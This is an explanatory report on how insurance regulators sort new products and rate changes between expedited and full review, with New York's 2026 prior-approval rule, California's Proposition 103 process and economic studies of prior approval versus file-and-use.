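# Expedited and full review of new products: sorting by novelty and signed attestation

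## Why regulators sort new products, and the terms they use

In expedited review, a regulator lets familiar products reach the market quickly and keeps its full examination for novel ones. Insurance supervisors have the oldest and most explicit rules of this kind. Futures exchanges and makers of medical devices work under similar rules, and the same approach could in principle apply to releases of advanced AI models. To use the fast route, a firm often needs one of its officers, its board or its actuary to sign a statement that the product meets the rules.

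### Many filings, few reviewers

An insurer that wants to sell a new policy or change an existing one sends the regulator a set of documents called a filing. A form filing covers the contract wording, and a rate filing covers the prices. For example, a home insurer makes a form filing to stop covering burst pipes and a rate filing to raise premiums by 5%.

In the United States each state regulates insurance, and the state regulators work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Their shared electronic system handles more than half a million transactions a year, according to the NAIC's *Product Filing Review Handbook* (2024). Most filings modify existing programs, often because a law has changed or a court has ruled. A reviewer can approve some of them on receipt, while others need an actuary and a lawyer.

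Few people do this work. Delaware's insurance department had 108 employees in 2025, including fraud investigators and complaint handlers, and its property and casualty team reviewed 20,054 policy forms that year, or about 80 every working day, according to the department's *Department of Insurance Releases 2025 Data* (2026). Some states depend on one person to review the statistical models behind insurers' prices. The NAIC offers states help with these reviews, and a state will often sign up only as a backup in case its own expert on models resigns.

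The Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Commission, known as the Insurance Compact, reviews life insurance, annuities and some related products once on behalf of 48 member jurisdictions. Its *2025 Annual Report* lists eight product reviewers and actuaries and records 1,120 primary filings for the year. These included a run of filings for index-linked variable annuities, retirement contracts whose returns depend on a market index, which averaged 12 forms each. The office also had a vacant actuary's post and was moving to a new filing system, and it closed its expedited queue for parts of the year. Fast and slow reviews draw on the same staff, so a few hard filings can delay the easy ones.

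A small number of filings can hurt many people. An insurer that promises too much for too low a premium may trade for years before the shortfall appears, and by then thousands of households hold the contract. Slow review also has drawbacks. The NAIC says faster review benefits both consumers and companies. NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurers with an obvious interest in the matter, complains that rate regulation badly slows the approval of new products even where insurers compete.

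Regulators may fast-track a product for reasons other than familiarity. *FDA Unveils Voucher Program for High Priority Therapeutic Products*, from the insurer Medmarc, describes a US Food and Drug Administration program that would cut drug review from 10–12 months to one or two. A drug may qualify because it addresses a health crisis or an unmet need, even if it is entirely new. The agency is sorting drugs by the value of faster review, whereas a regulator that sorts by novelty assumes that unfamiliar products are more likely to cause harm.

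### Ways of filing

Insurance law has established terms for when a firm may start selling. The examples below come from the NAIC's *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers' Compensation, Title* (2025), a chart of state rules on prices.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The firm may not use the product or price until the regulator approves it, or until a set period passes without objection | Pennsylvania, personal car insurance: 60 days, with a possible 30 more |
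| Deemer provision | A filing counts as approved if the regulator has not acted within a stated number of days | Iowa, workers' compensation: 30 days, with a possible 15 more |
| Flex rating | Price changes within a stated band need no prior approval; larger ones do | Connecticut, personal insurance: 6% up or down |
| File-and-use (US) | The firm files first and may then use the product or price without waiting for approval | Ohio, homeowners' insurance |
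| Use-and-file | The firm may launch first and must file within a set time afterwards | Arizona, most property and casualty insurance: 30 days |

The width of a flex band is a political choice. NCOIL's *Property/Casualty Flex-Rating Regulatory Improvement Model Act* (2026), a template from a national body of state legislators who work on insurance, sets it at 12%, twice Connecticut's figure. The 12% limit applies to the overall statewide change in an insurer's personal-lines rates.

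The differences between these labels are smaller than they seem. Wisconsin has file-and-use with a 30-day wait for most property and casualty rates, and Maryland has prior approval with a 30-day deemer for many of its own. In both states, an insurer that files a new rate and hears nothing for 30 days can start charging it. The legal position afterwards differs, because under file-and-use the regulator has not approved the rate and can still disapprove it later. Research that compares states by label alone may therefore be comparing rules that work in almost the same way.

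In India, file-and-use has meant nearly the opposite of what it means in the United States. Under the rules of the Insurance Regulatory and Development Authority of India (IRDAI), an insurer may market a file-and-use product only after filing it and receiving a product number from the regulator, which Americans would call prior approval. Use-and-file means the same in both countries. IRDAI extended it to most life insurance products in June 2022, as it announced in *Insurance product approvals made easy* (2022).

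### Tracks and signatures

An expedited track is a review with shorter deadlines or fewer checks, open only to products that meet entry conditions. Full review is the regulator's complete examination, finished before launch. The Insurance Compact has both. It aims to finish a first reading of the forms in a regular filing within 30 business days. The Compact's *Seven Years of Expedited Review* (2026) reports that expedited filings took an average of 11.5 business days to reach approval in 2026.

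A novelty exclusion bars a product from the expedited track because the product, or one of its features, is new. The entry conditions in the Insurance Compact's *Expedited Review Process Overview* come close to one. A company should already hold an approval for the same type of insurance, so a product that is new to the company normally goes through full review, though the Compact's office can waive this condition. The office also excludes index-linked variable annuity contracts from the track. It says it aims to admit filings suited to rapid review, and it may have excluded these contracts as much for their complexity as for their newness.

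An attestation is a signed statement by a named person or body that a product meets stated requirements, with consequences if the statement is false. In a circular in force from April 2023, IRDAI prescribed the wording of one such attestation. The signatory certifies that the product complies with the Insurance Act 1938 and other applicable law, and undertakes that the insurer will produce the full set of documents within two days of a request.

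Self-certification lets a firm's own attestation replace some or all of the regulator's review before launch. In Minnesota, a car or home insurer's rate filing can take effect at once if an officer signs a certification that it complies with the law. Insurers have long wanted more of this. In 2002, a group of their trade associations sent the NAIC a plan for self-certifying rates and forms and argued that states that require prior approval had the most to gain, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurers Issue Blueprint for Self-Certification of Rates and Forms* (2002).

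An insurer that certifies its compliance may wait as long as one that does not. Under Alaska's rule for health insurance forms, as listed in the NAIC's *Filing Requirements Health Insurance Forms and Rates*, an insurer that supplies a compliance certificate files under file-and-use, with a 30-day wait. An insurer that supplies none goes through prior approval with a 30-day deemer, which means the form counts as approved if the regulator does not respond within 30 days. In that case both insurers wait equally long, and the certificate mainly moves responsibility from the state to the company.

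An appointed actuary is the actuary an insurer must by law name to certify matters such as premiums and reserves. For example, the actuary might certify that the premiums on a new annuity are enough to pay for its guarantees. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Each law sets the threshold differently, for instance by the amount of computation used in training.

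### Four questions to ask of any such system

1. Who decides the track? At the Insurance Compact the office must accept each expedited filing, and it can withdraw its consent later. In Alaska a property and casualty insurer picks between prior approval and file-and-use for its forms and tells the regulator which one it is using, as the NAIC's *Form Filing Methods for Property/Casualty* (2024) records. A firm that chooses its own track has a reason to describe its product as familiar.

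2. What counts as new? The novelty may lie in the type of product, in one feature, or only in the firm's lack of experience with it. Many state rules do not ask about novelty at all and sort by something easier to observe: the size of a price change, the competitiveness of the market, or the size of the customer, on the theory that a large company can look after itself.

3. Who signs? Minnesota wants an officer of the insurer. Florida wants a notarized certification before a commercial policy form can go through file-and-use. The title of the signatory matters less than what he or she stands to lose if the statement is false, and who would find out.

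4. What does the regulator check after launch? A Florida car insurer that uses a rate first and files it afterwards must return the excess premium if the state finds the rate excessive. In India the regulator can order a non-compliant insurer to withdraw the product, and can also take away its right to launch without approval, according to Conventus Law. A power to disapprove later is worth little if nobody looks.

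### Price, wording and safety

"Review" covers several different jobs. A price reviewer checks whether a rate is high enough to pay claims without being excessive or unfairly discriminatory. For an established product, the reviewer can work from past claims, and the percentage change in price is a natural measure of the change's novelty. Mistakes can often be reversed, as the Florida refund shows.

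Checking a policy's wording means comparing it with a list of legal requirements. The NAIC has designed checklists so that insurers can do this themselves before they file. Wording is the easiest thing for an officer to certify honestly, because the officer can check it by reading the policy. However, a badly drafted exclusion may cause harm only years later, when the insurer refuses a claim.

States review rates and policy forms separately, and they differ on which needs more care. Illinois lets car and home insurers charge a new rate and file it within 10 days, but requires approval of policy forms before they are used. Maryland requires prior approval for many property and casualty rates and allows file-and-use for forms.

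A safety reviewer has to predict what a product will do in use, but the best evidence may not exist until people have used it, and refunding buyers would not reverse any injuries. US medical device law partly avoids this problem by letting a maker argue that its device is substantially equivalent to an older one, so the decision depends on that comparison.

Evidence about one kind of review may therefore not apply to another. If a study found that car premiums were the same under file-and-use as under prior approval, the finding would be useful evidence about prices, but it would give no reason to think that a hospital's infusion pumps could go without review. Some insurance products raise problems closer to those of safety review. A long-term guarantee sold at too low a price is like an unsafe device in that the fault stays hidden for years, and by the time it appears, the insurer may be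 unable to pay.

### What sorting can gain: an invented example

The following figures are invented. A regulator receives 200 filings a year, of which 10 are harmful, and has 4,000 reviewer hours. Full review takes 40 hours per filing and catches 80% of the harmful filings it covers. Expedited review takes 5 hours and catches 20%.

Full review of everything would need 8,000 hours, twice what the regulator has. Suppose instead that it applies a novelty test, sends the 60 newest-looking filings to full review and expedites the other 140. That takes 60 × 40 + 140 × 5 = 3,100 hours. The number of harmful filings it catches depends on how many of the 10 are among the 60. Call that number *k*:

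caught = 0.8*k* + 0.2(10 − *k*) = 2 + 0.6*k*

| Policy | Hours | Harmful filings caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of all 200 | 8,000 (unaffordable) | 8.0 |
| Expedited review of all 200 | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| 60 to full review, 8 of the 10 harmful among them | 3,100 | 6.8 |
| 60 to full review, 5 of the 10 harmful among them | 3,100 | 5.0 |
| 60 to full review, drawn at random (3 harmful among them) | 3,100 | 3.8 |

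The last three rows take the same number of hours. With a good test, the regulator gets most of the benefit of reviewing everything in well under half the hours. With a test unrelated to harm, it does no better than if it chose filings at random. It could use the 900 hours left over to move 25 more filings to full review, but if it also drew those at random, its catch would rise only from 3.8 to about 4.6, still below the 5.0 that a mediocre test achieves without the extra hours.

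The example counts every harmful filing as equally bad, though one insolvency can outweigh many unfair clauses, and it ignores any harm that an attestation deters or a later check repairs. It also holds *k* fixed, which overstates how well the regulator would do, because a firm that knows the test can design or describe a new product so that it passes for an old one. If that lowered *k* from 8 to 5, the regulator would work the same 3,100 hours and catch 1.8 fewer harmful filings, because the value of an expedited tier depends on how strongly novelty is linked to harm.

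## Insurance rate approval in New York and California

New York and California sort insurance rate filings by the change in price rather than by novelty. Both require prior approval for car insurance increases and have recently rewritten their rules. New York ended an exemption for small increases in November 2026, and California has spent two years trying to finish its reviews on time.

### The legal standard and the count of states

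State laws generally require that insurance rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. A rate is excessive if it is well above what expected claims, expenses and a reasonable profit justify. It is inadequate if it is too low to cover expected claims and expenses, and unfairly discriminatory if customers with the same expected costs pay different prices. Suppose a car insurer expects to spend $900 a year on claims and $250 on expenses for each car. A premium of $1,200 leaves a modest profit, and $1,800 looks excessive. A premium of $1,000 is inadequate because it is less than the $1,150 the insurer expects to spend.

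New York also requires that rates not be "otherwise unreasonable" (N.Y. Insurance Law, *Rates or rating plans*). Legislators can also forbid a price difference regardless of the claims data. For example, New York's 2026 budget law stops car insurers from using occupation, education, homeownership or ZIP code as the primary basis for rates, with limited exceptions, according to *Auto Insurance Fraud and Litigation Reforms Included in Final State Budget* by Big I New York, a trade body of insurance agents.

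States differ more in when they apply the test. The summer 2025 edition of the NAIC chart of rate rules gives no totals, but sorting its rows by the rule for private cars gives this count for the 50 states and the District of Columbia:

| Rule for private-car rates | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | 11 | Alabama, California, Hawaii, New Jersey, New York, North Carolina, North Dakota, Pennsylvania, Tennessee, Washington, West Virginia |
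| Prior approval if the market is not competitive, a lighter rule if it is | 8 | Arkansas, Iowa, Kentucky, Maryland, New Hampshire, South Carolina, Vermont, Wyoming |
| File-and-use | 23 | Most of the rest, including Michigan, Ohio and Texas |
| Use-and-file | 6 | Arizona, Idaho, Illinois, Missouri, Oklahoma (in competitive markets), Utah |
| Insurer chooses file-and-use or use-and-file | 1 | Florida |
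| Other | 2 | Massachusetts (commissioner sets rates, or file-and-use), New Mexico (no filing in competitive markets) |

The totals could change by a state or two. Indiana's entry, for instance, lists file-and-use for property and casualty insurance but also lists motor vehicles as an exempt line. The count also depends on the type of insurance. Florida, Kansas, Minnesota and Wisconsin require prior approval for workers' compensation but not for private cars.

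Most of the 11 prior-approval states have a deemer. The period is 30 days in Hawaii, Tennessee and Washington, though Tennessee can extend it by 30 days and Washington by 15. It is 60 days in California, North Dakota, West Virginia and Pennsylvania. New Jersey sets its timetable by the size of the change. An insurer gets a decision in 30 days if it stays within 3% of its old rate, and in 45 days if it stays within 7%.

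### How New York's flex rating worked

New York required prior approval for private-car insurance rates from 2001, then moved to flex rating on 1 January 2009 to enhance competition, according to the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Preamble* to the flex-rating rules. Flex rating let insurers raise or lower rates by up to 5% without prior approval. An older version of the same statute, which still appeared in the New York Code's *Flexible Rating For Nonbusiness Automobile Insurance Policies* (2006), had set the limit at 7%.

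An insurer could make up to two increases in any 12 months on a file-and-use basis, provided that together they stayed within 5%. The state compounded the two increases. If the first is *a* and the second is *b*, the test was:

(1 + *a*)(1 + *b*) − 1 ≤ 5%

An insurer could raise its rates by 2.5% in February and 2.4% in August without approval, because the two increases compound to 4.96% (1.025 × 1.024 = 1.0496). An August increase of 2.5% would have needed approval, because the total would have been 5.06%. After the February and August increases, a third increase of any size needed approval until the following February, because the insurer had already made the two allowed in 12 months. The February increase then dropped out of the 12-month window, and the insurer could add up to about 2.5% more. The New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Rules and standards governing proposed file and use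 overall average rate changes* include a similar example, with increases of 2.9% and 2%.

If the department approved an increase of more than 5%, the insurer had to wait 12 months before using the band to raise rates again without approval.

The band applied to the insurer's overall average rate, weighted across its coverages and insured cars. The New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Definitions* gives the example of an average rising from $1,000 to $1,200, a change of 20%. Changes for individual drivers could differ widely from the average. If an insurer raised premiums by 14% for half of its business and cut them by 4% for the other half, its average rate would rise by 5%, which is within the band.

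Under a separate limit, changes made without prior approval could not move the total premium on any individual policy by more than 30% in 12 months, according to the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Rules and standards governing nonbusiness automobile insurance policy premium change limitations*. Insurers had to meet this limit by adjusting their base rates or rating factors, and could not just cap a customer's final bill.

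Rating factors are adjustments for things like a driver's age, record and territory. An insurer could change them without approval if its overall average rate stayed the same, and the change did not count as one of its two increases. The New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Rules and standards governing changes in rating factors* gives the harmless example of an insurer adding a factor for a new model year by following its existing rule for model years. But the provision did not limit insurers to familiar factors, so an insurer could apparently introduce an unfamiliar one on the same terms if the average did not change and no policy changed by more than 30%.

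Before the 2026 amendment, New York's flex rating statute required an insurer to send each policyholder written notice 30 to 60 days before the policy period ended, with the specific reasons for the rate change (New York State Senate, *Flexible rating for nonbusiness automobile insurance policies*). The insurer also had to file the change with the state, and an increase could start only with a new policy period. Supporters of repeal sometimes made flex rating sound looser than it was. Hudson Valley Post's *New York Changing What Insurance Companies Do To Your Rates*, for example, incorrectly claims that insurers could raise bills without explaining the increase to anyone.

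An insurer that took the full 5% increase every year could still raise its average rate by almost 28% in five years without needing advance approval. Bronx Times' *New York now requires state approval* reports that, according to the governor's office, premiums in New York reach $4,000 a year. A single 5% increase on a $4,000 premium comes to $200.

### New York's repeal in 2026

New York's legislature ended flex rating for increases through the budget law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in May 2026. The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates insurers, proposed the matching regulation in September and took comments until 9 November. The final rule took effect on 27 November 2026 (Simpson, 2026, *New York Finalizes Rule Requiring Prior Approval of Auto Rate Increases*). Every increase in private-car rates now needs approval, whatever its size.

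The new rule does not apply to rate filings that insurers submitted before 27 November, which stay under the old one. Decreases of up to 5% still need no approval, so that insurers can pass savings on quickly. However, the legislature has scheduled the repeal of the whole flex-rating section for 27 May 2030, and from then on decreases will need approval too, according to InsureReinsure's *New York Department of Financial Services Informs Insurers* (2026), a law firm's summary of the department's circular letter.

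Hochul presented the rule as a way to make car insurance affordable and said insurers would need approval for increases "no matter how small". Kaitlin Asrow, the department's acting superintendent, said the rule would subject every increase to "comprehensive and independent review", according to Insurance Journal's *New York Proposes Rule to Require Prior Approval* (2026).

Insurers backed most of the budget's car insurance reforms, which also tackled staged accidents and restricted lawsuits, but their trade groups questioned this one. Two property and casualty insurance trade groups accepted that the department was carrying out the law but worried about competition, the supply of coverage and insurers' long-term finances, according to the department's own summary of comments, as described in World Journal's *紐約車險新規 小幅漲價也須核准 11月27日前申請適用原彈性定價*. Simpson quotes industry representatives who argued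 that flexibility helps keep the market "healthy, competitive, and financially stable".

Neither side offered much evidence on this particular change. *New York says new auto insurance rule could lower costs* (2026) points out that the proposal does not cap rates, order reductions or estimate what drivers would save. Hochul cited Florida, where rates fell by 7.4% after a series of car insurance reforms. Because Florida lets car insurers choose between file-and-use and use-and-file, its experience is not evidence for prior approval, though it may support New York's changes to lawsuits and fraud law. The insurers described a general benefit of flexibility without showing how much of it depended on increases of under 5%. Economists' studies comparing premiums under the two kinds of regime are a better guide than either side's statements.

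The new rule removes insurers' incentive to split a large increase into smaller ones. Under flex rating, an insurer that needed 8% could avoid review altogether by taking 4.9% at once and the rest a year later. But insurers may now hesitate to cut rates. If an insurer cuts them by 4% and claims turn out worse than expected, it must ask permission for the increase of about 4.2% needed to restore the old rates.

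The department also has more filings to review, and the law limits its review time. A filing for private-car rates takes effect unless the department disapproves it within 30 days. The superintendent can extend this period by 30 days for cause and by another 15 for further cause, for a total of 75 days, compared with 45 in the NAIC chart. If the insurer omits supporting data that the department needs, the period begins when the data arrive.

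It is unclear how this deemer fits with the department's description of the new rule. DFS says insurers need "express" approval for an increase, which suggests that silence is not enough. But the general statute on rate filings, in its July 2026 version, still lets private-car rates take effect by default, except as the flex-rating section provides. If the deemer applies to small increases, a busy department could let them through without a decision, and the practical difference from the old system would be a delay of a month or more.

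Under the same budget, New York also requires a car insurer to return money to its policyholders if its underwriting gains over three years exceed the expected profit by more than 5% of earned premiums. This after-the-fact check applies however the insurer raised its rates, so it would cover excessive profits from a series of small increases as well as from a single large one that the department had approved.

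New York extended flex rating to insurers of for-hire vehicles, such as taxis, within a year of closing it to increases in another kind of car insurance. From 1 December 2025, under a provision published by the New York State Senate, these insurers could raise their average rates by up to 5% in 12 months without prior approval.

### California's Proposition 103

California voters adopted Proposition 103 in 1988. It requires prior approval for car, home and most other property and casualty insurance rates, and it gives members of the public a formal part in the review. Under the state's Insurance Code, an application goes through these steps:

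1. The insurer files an application with the California Department of Insurance and may not use the new rate yet.

2. The department gives public notice of the application, which starts a 60-day period.

3. Within 45 days of the notice, a consumer or a consumer's representative may request a hearing. The commissioner, the elected official who heads the department, must hold one if the proposed change is more than 7% for personal insurance or 15% for commercial insurance. Below those thresholds the commissioner may refuse, with written findings, and may also call a hearing without any request.

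4. If 60 days pass without a hearing or a disapproval, the rate counts as approved.

5. A second deemer covers slower cases. The rate counts as approved 180 days after the department receives the application, unless the commissioner has disapproved it after a hearing or extraordinary circumstances exist.

The outsiders who take part, called intervenors, are usually consumer groups with their own actuaries and lawyers. An intervenor that represents consumers' interests and makes a substantial contribution to the decision can recover its reasonable fees from the insurer that applied for the rate. This gives the department a second set of reviewers at no direct cost to the state. It also gives the insurer another party to satisfy, and an intervenor may review the same figures as the department's staff.

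An insurer that asks for an increase below the 7% threshold still needs approval, unlike one within New York's old 5% band, but it avoids the risk of a compulsory hearing. A home insurer that charges an average of $2,000 could ask for 6.9%, or $138, and the commissioner would be free to refuse a hearing. At 7.1%, the commissioner would have to hold one if someone requested it in time. Insurers therefore have a reason to ask for slightly less than 7% and come back later for more.

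### Why the deadlines slipped

California insurers often waived the 60-day deadline for a decision on their rate applications. A rate is deemed approved at the deadline only if the commissioner has neither disapproved it nor called a hearing, and a contested hearing can take much longer than another round of questions. An insurer whose application was still under discussion near day 60 therefore usually did better to give the department more time than to insist on the deadline and face a hearing or a refusal.

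Commissioner Ricardo Lara tried to restore the timetable with a bulletin in August 2024. In a statement reproduced in InsuranceNewsNet's *California to fast track rate review process* (2024), he treated delay as a shared responsibility. He wanted insurers to submit complete applications, intervenors to avoid duplicating his experts' work, and his own department to review applications thoroughly within the legal timelines. The bulletin also announced a "data reconciliation tool", a check that insurers must complete when they submit an application. Lara's department ran the process he was describing, so his account does not settle how much of the delay came from each party.

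He needed to act urgently because insurers had pulled back from California's home insurance market as wildfire losses mounted, and many of those that stayed had asked for large rate increases. An insurer that cannot get an adequate rate in reasonable time can stop writing new policies, and the state's rate review does not help people who cannot buy a policy.

Under the California department's Complete Rate Application Regulation, an insurer must supply comprehensive information before the department gives public notice of the application. The 60-day period starts with that notice, so an incomplete application no longer uses up review time. New York gets a similar result by starting its period when the missing data arrive. In both states the deadline becomes easier to meet, but an insurer with poor paperwork may wait just as long as before, with more of the wait falling before the official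 start.

Insurance Journal's *California Adds Voluntary Review Before Insurers File Rate Applications* (2026) describes a further step that Lara introduced in October 2026, the Comprehensiveness Review Regulation. An insurer can submit its figures for a voluntary review before it formally applies. The department may publish the range of rates that its first analysis supports, the problems it found and the projected savings in premiums. If the department's figure is lower than the insurer's, the insurer can accept it or send more evidence. The insurer then files its formal application under Proposition 103, where intervenors can still take part and seek payment.

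This preliminary review keeps all the formal checks, so it is not an expedited track. It could save time if the department and the insurer settle most of their differences early. But it could also lengthen the process, because an intervenor may reject the agreed figure, and anyone can start disputing the published figure before the 60 days begin. An insurer confident in its data has little reason to volunteer unless early agreement leads to faster approval.

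### Size and direction instead of novelty

The same price change gets different treatment depending on the state and the date:

| Change in average private-car rate | New York under flex rating | New York from 27 November 2026 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| First increase in 12 months, 1% | File-and-use | Prior approval | Prior approval |
| Third increase in 12 months, 1% | Prior approval | Prior approval | Prior approval |
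| Increase of 8% | Prior approval | Prior approval | Prior approval, with a hearing if a consumer asks in time |
| Decrease of 4% | File-and-use | File-and-use until May 2030 | Prior approval |

Other states in the NAIC chart also set percentage thresholds. Alabama generally allows file-and-use for commercial insurers but requires prior approval for an overall increase of 10% or more. Georgia's commissioner may examine any filing and must examine an increase above 25%. Kentucky requires prior approval if an insurer's new rates would raise or lower any customer's premium by more than 25% in 12 months.

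A percentage is easier to apply than a test of novelty. An insurer and a regulator can calculate it from the same data and will usually agree on the answer, but they could argue at length about whether a pricing method is new. The percentage is also relevant to one of the three legal tests, because a large increase is more likely than a small one to make a rate excessive. It is much less useful for detecting unfair discrimination, since an insurer can shift costs from one group of drivers to another without changing its average rate.

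New York's exemption for rate decreases reflects a political judgment that, for now, it matters more to guard against excessive rates than inadequate ones. Drivers notice excessive rates at once, while inadequate rates take longer to become apparent.

States sometimes rule on new pricing methods separately from individual rate filings. In December 2024 California finalized regulations that let insurers base rates on catastrophe models, which simulate future disasters such as wildfires, and on the cost of reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves. The state tied both to commitments to expand coverage in areas at risk of wildfire. California allowed these methods before any insurer filed rates based on them, and those filings go through the same Proposition 103 process as any others.

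New York's current rule shows that a price test can sort filings very differently from a novelty test. A car insurer whose repair costs have gone up must wait for approval to raise its average rate by 1%, even if it calculates the increase exactly as it did the year before. A competitor that uses an unfamiliar pricing model to cut its average rate by 4% can file the change and start using it.

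## What studies find about prior approval and file-and-use

Economists have studied insurance rate regulation since the 1970s, and much of their evidence comes from US car insurance. On balance, prior approval seems to make little difference to average premiums in the long run. Shortages have followed where regulators held rates well below costs, but only some prior-approval states have done this. Insurers' trade groups and a consumer group produced or paid for much of the research. A state's legal label is also often a poor guide to how its regulator behaves.

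### The case for each system

Supporters of prior approval argue that buyers cannot protect themselves. A driver who compares quotes can see which is cheapest but not whether all of them are too high, and few homeowners read the dozens of pages of definitions and exclusions in a policy. Many buyers also cannot go without insurance, because the law requires it of most drivers and mortgage lenders require it of homeowners.

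Affordable premiums also protect everyone else on the road, because an uninsured driver may be unable to pay for the injuries he causes. In her review *Efficiency Consequences of Rate Regulation in Insurance Markets*, Tennyson (2007) concludes against rate regulation but accepts that cheaper cover for risky drivers could in theory leave everyone better off if it led them to buy insurance.

Correcting a price afterwards can be difficult. Under file-and-use, if the regulator rejects a rate, the insurer must withdraw it and adjust its customers' premiums. However, Tennyson describes these systems as largely passive, so the regulator may never notice an excessive rate. Some customers may also have switched insurers or dropped their cover by the time a refund arrives.

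Supporters of file-and-use reply that competition already restrains prices. In unregulated insurance markets, the four largest firms usually serve less than half of customers, and insurers' profits tend to fall when premiums rise fastest. This suggests that rising claims, rather than overcharging, drive most increases. Insurers may also stop taking new customers when regulators are slow to approve increases.

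In *Price Regulation and Its Effects on Insurance Markets*, a report for the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, Grace (2025) argues that regulators want low prices for political reasons and forget that insurers can leave the market. A commissioner who approves an unpopular price increase is blamed at once, while a shortage caused by refusing it may not appear until someone else holds the job.

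### Premium growth and the California example

*Nationwide Study of Auto Insurance Regulation Finds that Consumers Fare Better* (2008), by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, gives the most favorable figures for prior approval. It compares car insurance in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Between 1989 and 2005, rates rose by 54% in the 15 prior-approval states, a smaller increase than under any other system except that of the one state that set rates itself. Insurers' profits were slightly lower in the prior-approval states than elsewhere, and competition was about the same. California had the smallest increase of any state, at 12.9%.

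The federation grouped states by their rules and compared the groups' results, so differences in crashes, lawsuits or medical costs could explain some of the gap. The study also starts just after Proposition 103 of 1988, which ordered a 20% cut in premiums after years of rapid increases.

*Impact of rate regulation on the personal auto insurance market* (Brinkmann, Watkins and Webb, 2024), a report that NAMIC commissioned from the actuarial firm Milliman, gives growth rates for both periods. In the eight years before Proposition 103, California's average premium grew by 11.7% a year, against 8.8% in the rest of the country. From 1989 to 1998 it grew by 2.9% a year, against 6.6% elsewhere. Growth over the two periods together works out at about 6.7% a year in California and 7.6% elsewhere, so California's premiums still grew more slowly, but by a much smaller margin than in the later period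 alone.

Other changes also held California's premiums down. Between 1990 and 1998, crash rates fell by 51% in California and by 15% in the rest of the country, and the state's supreme court restricted lawsuits against insurers. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that lower claims explain most of the slowdown and that insurers could have cut prices further. Proposition 103 may have caused part of the fall in claims by giving drivers financial reasons to be careful, though other states also had discounts for safe drivers.

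California's record also poses a problem for opponents of prior approval. In the decade after Proposition 103, insurers did not leave the state's car insurance market, and its residual market did not grow. A residual market, which is a state-organized source of cover for people whom ordinary insurers turn down, usually grows when regulators hold prices too low.

The timing problem goes beyond California. Tennyson points out that states have often brought back strict regulation when premiums were rising fast. Premium growth is likely to slow after a spike under any system, which makes a new rule look effective. But if high-cost states are more likely to adopt prior approval, comparing premium levels at a single date makes the rule look harmful. About half of the prior-approval states have above-average liability premiums, and Brinkmann and colleagues warn against concluding that prior approval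 caused the higher premiums.

### Premiums compared with claims

Many researchers use loss ratios to allow for differences in the cost of claims. A loss ratio is the share of premiums that goes on claims:

loss ratio = claims and the cost of handling them ÷ premiums

If an insurer collects $1,000 and spends $650 on claims, its loss ratio is 65%. A higher ratio leaves less for expenses and profit.

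According to Tennyson, several statistical studies, including work by the insurance economist Scott Harrington in 1987 and 2002, found that regulation raised loss ratios on average, meaning that insurers paid out a larger share of premiums in claims. But Brinkmann and colleagues read the research as showing little or no long-run effect on rates.

Both findings can be true if regulation raises claims but not premiums. If claims rise from $650 to $700 on a $1,000 premium, the loss ratio goes up from 65% to 70%, and the customer pays the same as before. Tennyson and two co-authors found that claims costs per insured car were higher in regulated states. One explanation is that risky drivers have less reason to drive carefully or avoid making small claims when a state limits how much extra they pay. Researchers found that claims costs in Massachusetts were up to 50% above the expected level when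 careful drivers subsidized risky ones.

More recent loss ratios differ little between systems. Brinkmann and colleagues list 12 prior-approval states. Loss ratios in those states averaged 66.0% for 2013–2022, compared with a median of 65.6% for all states. This simple comparison cannot rule out an effect in particular states, but it gives no sign that insurers in prior-approval states as a group pay out much more of each premium dollar.

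Opponents also argue that delays make prices and profits less stable, because insurers fall behind rising costs and then catch up in larger steps. US studies, including Harrington's, have tended to find more volatile loss ratios under prior approval, though Canadian data did not show this pattern. Brinkmann and colleagues report wider swings in California than in Illinois, where insurers do not need approval. The difference was modest in the last ten years of their data, when California's loss ratio ranged from 52.7% to 81.1% and Illinois's from 54.1% to 79.6%.

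### Shortages and withdrawals

The evidence against strict regulation is strongest where states held prices far below costs. In South Carolina, the residual market covered nearly 30% of cars in 1998. The state loosened its rules in 1999, and by 2000 the share was under 5%. The number of insurers nearly doubled within a year. In New Jersey, more than 20 car insurers left over about ten years. After the state's 2003 reforms, the number of insurers rose from 17 to 39.

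Both states changed other rules along with their approval rules. South Carolina relaxed its limits on how insurers could price different groups of drivers, and New Jersey removed a rule that forced insurers to accept almost anyone. Brinkmann and colleagues, despite their sponsor's interest, blame the shortages on aggressive rate suppression rather than on prior approval itself. Prior approval made the suppression possible, but other states with the same power did not use it that way.

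Massachusetts law provided for file-and-use, but it also let the commissioner set all car insurance rates in any year when he found competition unworkable, and commissioners did so every year from 1978 to 2006. A researcher who classified states by statute would therefore have put one of the country's strictest systems in the lenient group. Massachusetts let insurers compete on price from 2007, and Grace reports that nine new firms entered and prices fell by an average of 8.2%.

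New York's experience was milder. An insurers' association counted 215 car insurers there before the state loosened prior approval in 1995, and 276 in 2000. After the state restored prior approval in 2001, the number fell to 263 by 2004, so most of the increase remained.

Tennyson describes a near consensus among insurance scholars that rate regulation mainly makes a reasonably competitive market less efficient. She also says many states regulate lightly, and the clearest damage in her review comes from states that regulated more heavily. A survey she wrote up for the Insurance Research Council, an industry research body, found similar opinions. The council surveyed current and former members of a scholarly insurance association in early 2013, and 161 replied, nearly three-quarters of them university faculty. Insurance Journal's *Prior Approval of Auto Rates Does Not Benefit Consumers* reports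 that most believed drivers did no better under prior approval. These respondents knew the research well, but their opinions are not additional evidence of regulation's effects.

### How long approval takes

In the 12 prior-approval states that Brinkmann and colleagues studied, the average time from filing to decision rose from 60 days in 2013 to 97 in 2022. Their figures cover the ten largest car insurers in each state and leave out filings that did not change the overall rate. Pennsylvania's average rose from 31 days to 67. California's was 117 days in 2013 and peaked at 372 for filings made in 2021, during a period when the state approved almost no changes.

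Long waits can hurt an individual insurer. Wawanesa General asked California for a rate increase in December 2021. A year later the rating agency AM Best downgraded the company, citing poor results and its failure to secure adequate rates. California approved the increase in March 2023, and by August the company's parent had agreed to sell it to the Automobile Club of Southern California.

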